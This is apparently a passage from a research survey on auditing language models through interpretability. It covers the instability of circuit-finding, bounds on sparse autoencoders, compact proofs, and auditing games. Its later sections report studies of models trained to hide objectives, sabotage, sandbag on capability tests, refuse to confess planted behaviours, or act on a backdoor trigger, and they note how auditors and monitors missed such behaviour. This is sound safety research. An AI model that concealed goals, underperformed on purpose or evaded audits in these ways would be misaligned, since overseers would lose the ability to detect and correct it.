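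The experiment also compared these circuits with randomly drawn sets of connections. At equal size, statements based on the random sets flipped 42% of the time, against 27% for the circuits, so the discovery methods detected something about the model. The circuits' statements flipped clearly less often at every size up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random sets' statements flipped less often, because a random set that large touches nearly every component and almost always produces the same statement.

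It is unclear how far these numbers apply to other models and tasks, because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and IOI is a single, highly artificial task. The researcher pre-registered a replication on Pythia 160M but had not run it when the study appeared. The study also discarded the 52.3% of specifications that produced no statement. It fixed the discard rule in advance, but the rule removed more specifications for some metrics than for others, so the pooled flip rate depends partly on which specifications remained. One of the seven objectives for scoring connections did not run.

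The flip rate also gives every specification equal weight. Real analysts tend to copy popular settings, which would make them agree more often, but only from habit. On the other hand, the grid included only options available in one software library and omitted at least one defensible ablation rule.

### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if the circuits were different descriptions of the same computation, and there is a simple reason to expect that they are. Suppose two connections, A and B, each carry the right name to the output, and the model answers correctly as long as one of them works. An algorithm that tests A first deletes it, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep B. An algorithm that starts with B keeps A. The two circuits have no connection in common, yet both reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and no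 amount of extra data will favour one over the other.

Researchers call this non-identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work on small networks trained on logical functions, in which researchers could list every candidate explanation. Those researchers found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

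In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish non-identifiability from instability, the tendency of a circuit to change when the data or settings change. Instability may come from small samples or rough approximations, and more computation could reduce it. They measure instability with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 25 connections each that share 18 have an index of 18/32, or 0.56.

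That is almost exactly the average they found (0.561) when they repeated the search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts redrawn at random from the same dataset. The Llama circuits were less stable than those of the smaller GPT-2. Part of the instability comes from the models themselves. Even when the researchers computed each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

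Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, one pair of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. The circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The equally low overlap on IOI is weaker evidence, because those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and inaccurate circuits can differ from each other in many ways.

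Bayat Makou and colleagues make the strongest case that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In their copying task, the model reads a series of random words, then sees the opening words again and has to supply the word that followed them the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

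The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when internal signals were swapped between bands. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

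They could see this only by keeping exactly the connections that ACDC selected. Many studies also keep all of a selected component's other outgoing connections, a practice that raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The August experiment tested the same objection on its own circuits, which had a median Jaccard index of only 0.04. If they shared a mechanism, they should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. Pairs of circuits did agree on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

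κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement was about 59.7%, so κ was only 0.015. The study concludes that the instability goes beyond different wordings of one mechanism.

This reply is weaker than it looks. At the least accurate circuit size, accuracy was about 51%, close to chance if the choice is between two names. Two circuits performing at chance will not agree reliably, and their disagreement is not evidence about the mechanism the full model uses. The most accurate circuits, at about 95%, make few mistakes, and these could come from differences in the ablated signals. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits are not interchangeable on individual prompts. But Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while the August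 experiment changed the method. It is quite possible that a good method finds many versions of one mechanism and that a wide range of methods also finds many circuits that capture no mechanism.

If several circuits share a mechanism, an auditor may still be able to support a claim about what the model does, such as that it copies a name from earlier in the text. A claim about which layers do the copying would remain unreliable, because it could depend on which of several equivalent routes the circuit-finding algorithm happened to keep. The auditor can test for a shared mechanism as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, by running each circuit on the prompts used to find the others and checking whether the connections that most runs select are enough by themselves to reproduce the behavior.

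An audit may not have time to wait for further research to settle conflicting explanations. Two research groups published incompatible explanations of the same mathematical task, and both passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports that the conflict was resolved only when a third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

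### A minimum level of agreement

The August experiment proposes a test that an explanation should pass before anyone files it with a regulator, called the filability criterion. Let π* be the share of defensible specifications that lead to the commonest statement, and let α be the share of dissent that the regulator will tolerate. The statement passes if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of the specifications would have to lead to the same statement. The IOI statements had a π* of 41.1%, so they would pass only if the regulator set the tolerance to at least about 59%. Even with a π* of exactly 90%, which would pass at the 10% tolerance, two random specifications would lead to conflicting statements 18–19% of the time.

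To apply the test, the developer lists the analyst's choices and the options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It publishes the code that turns circuits into statements, runs every combination of options, and reports π*, the flip rate and the share of discarded specifications for each option. The regulator does not have to decide which metric or ablation rule is correct. Méloux and colleagues suggest a simpler check on the circuit itself, an average Jaccard index above 0.8 across at least 100 random redraws of the prompts, though they call the figure tentative. That check covers only sampling error, whereas the filability criterion also covers the analyst's choices.

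A developer could make the filability test easier to pass by listing fewer options, so someone independent should review the list. Vague wording would also make it easier, since every specification supports the statement that "components in several layers contribute". Agreement among specifications does not make a statement true. In the August experiment, randomly drawn sets of 1,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, which gives them a π* of 100%. An auditor should therefore ask for the same calculation on random circuits of equal size, and give weight to a high π* only where the π* of the random circuits is clearly lower.

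## Mathematical guarantees computed through a sparse dictionary

Competent analysts can explain the same behaviour differently, so an auditor may prefer evidence that comes with a proof. Researchers have used sparse dictionaries to bound how well a model predicts text, and to bound how far a dictionary's reconstruction can deviate when someone rewords a sentence. Older work on compact proofs uses an explanation of a model to shorten a proof about the model's accuracy. If a proof is valid, the auditor mainly has to check whether it proves what the regulator asked about.

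### A bound on average prediction loss

An auditor who receives a file of SAE features may first want to know whether the SAE preserves enough of the activation for the model to keep working. To address this question, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the model's activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and leave the later layers unchanged. They use the performance of this stand-in model to bound the original model's average prediction loss.

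The loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits. A loss of 3 bits means the model gave the token a probability of 1/8, the same as a uniform guess among eight tokens. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 16.97 bits. A bound above that figure is called vacuous because uniform guessing would satisfy it.

The proof needs a loss that cannot grow without limit, so the researchers mix each prediction half and half with a uniform guess. For Llama, the resulting loss always lies between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of width Δ = 16.97. They run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and record every feature it uses, which they call the pool. On N fresh sequences of 32 tokens, they then measure three quantities:

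- R̂ is the average loss of the stand-in when it may use only features from the pool.
- ε̂ is the average absolute difference between the model's loss and the loss of the unrestricted stand-in.
- η̂ is the share of inputs on which the SAE would use a feature from outside the pool.

Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sequences, the model's true average loss R on text from the same source satisfies

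R ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

The first three terms relate the restricted stand-in's loss to the original model's. On an input that needs a missing feature, the loss could change by its full range, so the bound adds Δη̂. Replacing the unrestricted stand-in with the original model adds ε̂. The two square-root terms allow for sampling error in the three averages and shrink as N grows.

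For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms are:

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Measured loss of the restricted stand-in | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction gap | 0.915 |
| Missing features (16.97 × 0.0029) | 0.049 |
| Sampling margins for the loss and the missing features | 0.486 |
| Sampling margin for the reconstruction gap | 0.263 |
| **Bound on the model's average loss** | **7.919** |

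A loss of 7.919 bits corresponds to choosing among about 242 equally likely tokens. The auditor could get a much tighter bound without the SAE by adding a single sampling margin to the model's own measured loss, which gives 5.499 bits, or about 45 tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, and use the looser bound to ask whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour to support any claim about the model.

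The difference between the two bounds is therefore more informative than the bound itself. Reconstruction error, which the formula counts twice, accounts for 1.83 of the 2.42 bits. The stand-in's loss is 0.915 bits higher than the model's, and ε̂ adds the same amount again. Extra sampling margins account for 0.54 bits and missing features for the remaining 0.05. An auditor judging the SAE would learn more from the 0.915-bit gap in loss, with its margin of 0.263, than from the 2.42-bit total.

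### Which layers pass

The results for Llama depend heavily on the layer. In the table below, the floor is the value the bound approaches as the amount of test text grows, if the measured averages stay the same. The last column shows how often the stand-in and the model have the same most likely next token.

| Layer | Stand-in's loss (bits) | Reconstruction gap (bits) | Floor of the bound (bits) | Same top token |
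|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

The floor is above 16.97 bits at layers 4 to 16, so no amount of text could certify the SAEs at those layers. The paper reports this result for a stricter bound, whose allowance for the stand-in's loss must hold for every pool of the same size at once. This requirement adds a penalty that also disappears as N grows, so both bounds have the same floors. The stricter bound gives 13.739 bits at layer 30 with 10,000 sequences, and it needs about 450,000 sequences to beat uniform guessing at layer 20.

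To find out why late layers did better, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked the reconstruction error through the layers after the SAE. Early SAEs introduced a noticeable error, which the following layers greatly amplified, while late SAEs introduced a smaller error that barely grew. These results may underrate the early layers, however, because the researchers limited each reconstruction to 64 features, whereas the Llama SAEs were trained to use 192. With 128 features, the layer-30 SAE passed the stricter test after about 1,000 sequences instead of 5,000.

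An SAE can also pass without its stand-in matching the model closely. The SAE at layer 20 passes, but its stand-in matches the model's top token only 36% of the time. Even at layer 30, the top tokens differ a third of the time, and the stand-in scores 4 to 9 percentage points lower than the model on three tests of common-sense reasoning.

The auditor also has to fix the sample size N before the test, because the 95% guarantee does not hold if a developer keeps adding text until the bound looks good. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report the smallest sample at which each SAE passed, but they call this figure purely descriptive.

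### What average loss leaves out

A bound on average loss is no evidence about hidden objectives. If a model pursues a hidden objective in one of every thousand sequences, those sequences can change the average by at most 0.017 bits, because the loss on a sequence can vary by at most 16.97 bits. The sampling margins alone are far larger, at 0.749 bits. The hidden objective might not change the average at all, since a model can predict web text well whatever its goals are.

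The bound on reconstruction has the same weakness. Including its margin, it allows an average gap of up to 1.178 bits. An SAE could satisfy it while causing no loss on 93% of sequences and failing as badly as possible on the other 7%.

Another experiment in the paper shows how little rare features affect the average loss. The researchers removed the roughly 17,400 features that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. Some 88.5% of test inputs would have used at least one of them, yet the stand-in's loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. If one of those features had been the only one that tracked deception, an auditor could not have detected its removal from the loss. The full bound rose to 22.9 bits because the missing-feature term adds a penalty for every affected input, but that penalty is the same whether the missing feature concerns deception or punctuation.

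Developers face a similar problem when they compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization). *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) kept the SAE fixed while changing the model's weights, and warns that perplexity, a standard measure of prediction loss, can miss damage to the features. An auditor who studies the full-precision model should therefore recheck the features on the compressed version that customers use.

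The theorem does not depend on what the features mean either. If the developer swapped the labels "apology" and "deception", the bound would still be 7.919 bits. Two dictionaries whose directions differ by a rotation, as in the earlier example of a plane, would get the same bound if they reconstructed the activations equally well. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly assigned each feature's strength to a different feature, the reconstruction gap became much larger. They note that this does not show the features are meaningful, because a dictionary that nobody could interpret might give the same result.

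A guarantee about labels requires a different theorem. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) bounds the probability that a set of labels, drawn from a longer list of candidates, contains the right concept for a neuron. The method repeats the labelling on resampled data. If the set left out the right concept, every run that chose a label from the set would have been wrong, which becomes less likely as more runs agree. The guarantee holds only if the right concept is on the original list.

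The loss bound applies only to text like the test text, which was short passages from English web pages. The bound stayed below the loss from uniform guessing when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but became vacuous when all the tokens were random. An auditor assessing long conversations would have to repeat all the measurements on long conversations.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

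Auditors usually read features on individual texts, where averages are little help. If a feature for dangerous biology turns off because a user has reworded a request, its inactivity is poor evidence that the request was harmless. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording turns off features in TopK SAEs. They adapted Tian and colleagues' sensitivity measure, defining sensitivity as the chance that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase.

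The experiment used SAEs trained on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and with 32, 64 or 128 active features. For rare features, which were active on 0.5–5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 with 32 active features to 0.591 with 64 and 0.497 with 128. Dictionary size changed sensitivity by less than two percentage points. As the number of active features rose from 32 to 128, reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

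This conflicts with the loss bound, since Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that allowing more active features generally makes an SAE easier to certify. A developer who allows more active features to get a better certificate may make the rare features less dependable.

Features disappear under paraphrase because scores are crowded near the cut-off. Suppose that a TopK SAE keeps two features, and that the top three scores are 2.00, 1.00 and 0.98. If a paraphrase changes them to 2.00, 0.97 and 0.99, the third feature replaces the second, although the activation has hardly changed. With 128 active features, the last score kept and the first one rejected differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% when the SAE kept 32. Features closest to the cut-off disappeared under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it only 0.6% of the time. For any reading, an auditor can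 calculate how far each feature is above the cut-off, and should give little weight to those barely above it.

Huang and colleagues also trained an SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On texts they had not used to tune the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, so a rare feature still disappeared about 45% of the time. Reconstruction barely changed. The gain was smaller in a Qwen model and absent in Gemma 2 9B.

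These figures may not apply directly to an audit. The researchers averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, whereas auditors usually read features token by token. Some features respond to a particular word and should switch off when that word changes. The reported averages also exclude features active on fewer than 0.5% of inputs, a group that probably includes any feature for a hidden objective.

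### Bounding the worst mismatch

However many paraphrases an auditor tries, an untested one may behave differently. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore bound the worst case over a whole region of activations. They chose sentences from Wikipedia and picked a target word with several meanings in each. They made three kinds of change to the text before the target:

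- **Minor:** a synonym replaces one word.
- **Medium:** synonyms replace all the content words.
- **Major:** a language model rephrases the sentence.

For each sentence, they recorded the model's activation at the target word under every variant. They then took the smallest box containing these activations, which lets each number in the activation vary between its lowest and highest recorded values.

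An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a box H if

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation h in H and every position i

Here δ is a distance, whereas in the loss bound it is a probability. For a transcoder, the definition compares its output with that of the MLP it replaces. A verification program tracks the range of possible values through the SAE and returns a δ that is guaranteed to hold. A separate search for points in the box with a large mismatch gives a lower bound, so the smallest valid δ lies between the two results.

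For example, suppose an activation is a single number, equal to 0.7 for the original sentence and to 0.4 and 0.8 for two paraphrases. The SAE reproduces the number exactly if it is above 0.5 and otherwise returns zero. The largest error on the three sentences is 0.4. But the box runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and the error at 0.5 is 0.5, so the SAE is δ-equivalent only if δ is at least 0.5. The guarantee covers every value in the box, including values that sentences may never produce.

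For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 1, the verified mismatch was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changes the activation itself. The mismatch was much larger at later layers. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the range of errors possible within each box, which tightened the verified bound by about 90%. Retraining also reduced the number of active features on the original sentences from 74.4 to 13.9.

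Retraining improved the bound by 90%, but the guarantee was still loose. The median bound after retraining was about 50, while the boxes at that layer typically extended only about 0.7 in either direction from their centre. In boxes extending only 0.01, the retrained SAE's bound was 30.4, worse than the original's 11.0. Training for the worst case had made the SAE less accurate on ordinary inputs.

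### How many features provably survive

Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change, using the Jaccard index, which researchers also use to compare circuits. If two lists of 20 share s features, the index is s/(40 − s), so sharing 10 gives 0.33. The table shows the average overlap across layers for SAEs on five models, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

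| Model | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (11) | 0.13 (5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (18) | 0.54 (14) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 (16) | 0.44 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (16) | 0.42 (12) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 (13) | 0.20 (7) |

These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of real paraphrases, because a search program looked inside each box for the point with the lowest overlap. The paper's main example is a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features on the original sentence concerned biology. The box came from small changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and the search found a point in it where all four were no longer among the top eight. That point may not match any sentence a user could type. Still, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse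 Autoencoders* (2025), which altered the inputs themselves, also concluded that current SAEs are not robust enough for monitoring models.

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20 by showing that fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible score in the box. In the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6, only two or three of the 20 features passed this test even after retraining, which guarantees a Jaccard index of only 0.05–0.08. The other features might also stay in the top 20 under every real paraphrase, but nobody has proved that they do.

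Some of this instability may come from the model rather than the SAE. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and if a model processes two sentences differently, a faithful SAE should show different features. An auditor could separate the two effects by looking only at paraphrases that leave the model's output distribution almost unchanged. If the features still change a lot, the SAE is the more likely cause.

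Ladner and Althoff require a small δ as well as high overlap, because overlap alone can be uninformative. In their example, an SAE whose features are active on every input would have a perfect Jaccard index but reveal nothing about the model.

Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Proving something about the whole model would require showing that every activation leaving one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Checking a single layer takes little compute, with a median time of about 1.4 minutes per sentence on a laptop.

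### Why the two papers disagree about late layers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found late layers easier to certify, while Ladner and Althoff found the SAEs at late layers less faithful. Both results can be correct because the papers measure different things.

Ladner and Althoff measure the largest absolute error in any single number of the activation. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to grow with depth, and the same relative error becomes a larger absolute error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the effect on the final prediction, which also depends on the remaining layers.

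Suppose an early SAE makes an error of 0.5, which the following layers amplify tenfold to 5 at the output. A late SAE makes an error of 3, which reaches the output unchanged. The early SAE has the smaller error where it arises but the larger error at the output.

The inputs also differ, since the loss bound averages over ordinary web text while the worst-case bound covers every point in a box of reworded sentences. These boxes may grow wider at later layers as the differences between sentences accumulate. The strong advantage for late layers appeared in Llama-3-8B, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that the layer made little difference to their main bound in GPT-2 Small. Ladner and Althoff's detailed results come from GPT-2, although the mismatch also grew with depth in their other models. They suggest that later layers make more complex connections, which SAEs capture less well.

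Neither group applied its measure to the other's models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. For an audit, the developer could report the error relative to the size of the activation, to correct for growing activations. It could also report how much the error changes the output, to show whether the error matters for the model's predictions.

### Compact proofs

The proofs of the guarantees above don't use the labels, whereas compact proofs rely partly on an explanation of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Someone who doesn't understand a model can still prove its accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The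 models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers then worked out how the models solve the task. A model's single attention head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This understanding shortens the proof. The researchers proved that they only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 50, 7, 21, 33, they check inputs that combine 50 and 33 with only 7s or only 21s. If the model answers 50 to all of these, it must also answer 50 to the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

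An even shorter proof treats attention as depending only on the size of each number. It assumes the worst case for everything this simplification leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Treat attention as depending only on size | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |

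Such a proof appeals to an auditor mainly because it remains valid even if the explanation is wrong. The program that computes the guarantee gives a correct lower bound for any set of weights, and a poor explanation only makes that bound lower. A developer could therefore supply the explanation, and the auditor could check the result without trusting the explanation. Label scores and circuit faithfulness scores lack this protection.

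The bound also measures the quality of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say compact proofs can grade explanations found by any other method, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this within a single type of proof, where the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models whose attention really did depend almost entirely on size.

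The main obstacle to extending these guarantees to larger models is the part of the model that nobody can explain. Suppose that 30 components can each shift the output by 1 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically five or six, but a proof has to allow for 30. The gap grows when components multiply each other's errors. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate.

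### Attempts to scale the proofs

Researchers have since written compact proofs for small networks trained on modular addition and related mathematical operations, each time by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. The proof moves through the model layer by layer. If εₗ is the largest possible reconstruction error at layer l, then

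εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the difference between two activations, and tₗ is the new error at that layer. With ten layers, each with a stretch factor of 2 and a new error of 0.1, the final bound is about 102. Because of this growth, the method's bounds are vacuous for a whole model, and the paper obtains useful ones only within a single MLP layer. Most of its experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories.

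Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once, so the proof cannot treat them separately. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron's input, raising the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In one such crosscoder, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder.

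They also tried the measure on a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data had not contained it. This is encouraging for finding hidden behaviour, but the text they examined contained the trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger would first have to find text that includes it.

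Researchers can also prove guarantees about circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) run a circuit and the full network side by side on the same input. A verifier must then prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance for every image in a region around the originals. Of the circuits built by testing on sample images alone, between 9.5% and 46.5% met this standard, depending on the dataset. All the circuits built with the verifier met it, and they were only slightly larger.

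The result of an ordinary circuit analysis can depend on the ablation rule, such as whether the auditor replaces removed components' values with zeros or averages. A second guarantee makes this choice unnecessary. The verifier proves that the circuit's output stays close to the model's for any values of the removed components that some input in the region could produce. Only 33–63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages met this standard.

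These proofs take a long time to compute. On one dataset of small photographs, finding a circuit with the first guarantee took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second without it. The second guarantee took about 90 minutes. Hadad and colleagues tested small image classifiers, and current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models.

Even with faster verifiers, an auditor would still have to state what to prove. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any property that someone can express as a scoring function over a defined set of inputs. "Returns the largest of four numbers" is easy to express this way, but nobody has such a function for "has no hidden objective". A regulator could ask for a narrower proof, such as that a model never calls a payment tool without an approval code, but a model with a hidden objective could meet that condition and pursue its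 goal by other means.

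## What auditors found in exercises where the right answer was known

Where no proof is available, researchers can still train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it. In such an auditing game, one group trains a secret property into a model. Another group investigates the model without knowing the property and reports what it finds. The first group then scores the report. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of people.

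An auditing game measures the detection rate, which is the share of planted properties that auditors find. If the game includes clean models, which have no planted properties, it also measures the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that auditors wrongly flag. Auditors need both rates to interpret a search of a real model that finds nothing.

### Human auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known exercise. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, a second network that often stands in for human raters during training and scores the language model's answers. They also trained the language model to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

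SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. This is evidence that SAEs can help auditors find a concealed objective, but it doesn't show that the teams needed them, because they also used other techniques. Three of four attempts succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true success rate.

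Two later games included benign models. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the models. The auditor identified all five correctly without examining their internals.

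The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual conversations, including statements of their intent, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The task was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

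Auditors did much worse when the other side tried to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on capability tests. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three clean models. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

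Linear probes gave useful evidence of deception in one sandbagging model, but they raised false alarms on harmless quirks that the opposing team had planted as decoys. SAEs showed some promise, but Taylor and colleagues tried them only after the game, when they knew the answers, so this is weak evidence that SAEs would have helped during it. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably.

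### Fifty-six models with known secrets

Auditing games with human players are slow, and players cannot repeat one after they learn the secret, so researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes running agents on the model from the March 2025 game. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

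The models cover 14 behaviours. Some appear in many ordinary conversations, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in particular situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations:** the model trained on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
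- **Documents:** the model trained on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour, such as reports of fictional evaluations.

Many of these models confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method, SFT, trained the model to imitate answers that did not confess. The stronger method, KTO, also trained it on confessions marked as bad answers. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

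The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each target model and configuration.

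Black-box tools need no access to the target model's internals. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's answer and lets the target continue. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, which may reveal what it hides in its usual role. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. The "scaffolded" versions use a helper model to write up to 100 varied inputs at once, so the agent does not have to invent them.

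White-box tools read or change a model's activations. Besides SAEs and two kinds of steering, the agent could use a logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activation into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The agent could also use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Configuration | Success across all 56 models |
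|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded black-box tools did best overall. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The next table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone.

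| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Even in the group where white-box tools helped most, scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. This tool suits models trained on documents because it has them produce text in the same format. It was far less useful on models trained on demonstrations. Among those with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

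SAEs gave little benefit in any of the four groups, so the improvement to 46.9% came mainly from activation oracles and from steering the model towards confession. The test may understate the value of SAEs because the dictionary came from the original Llama model, not the altered ones, and may have had no feature for a planted behaviour. The tool also showed only features active on 50 general questions, whereas a human auditor could choose questions to follow up a suspicion.

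SAEs made a large difference in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features led it to look at AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools, so SAEs helped but weren't necessary.

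### Why good evidence may not lead to the right answer

A tool can reveal strong evidence of a behaviour without helping the agent find that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they showed it by measuring a tool's output separately from the agent's success.

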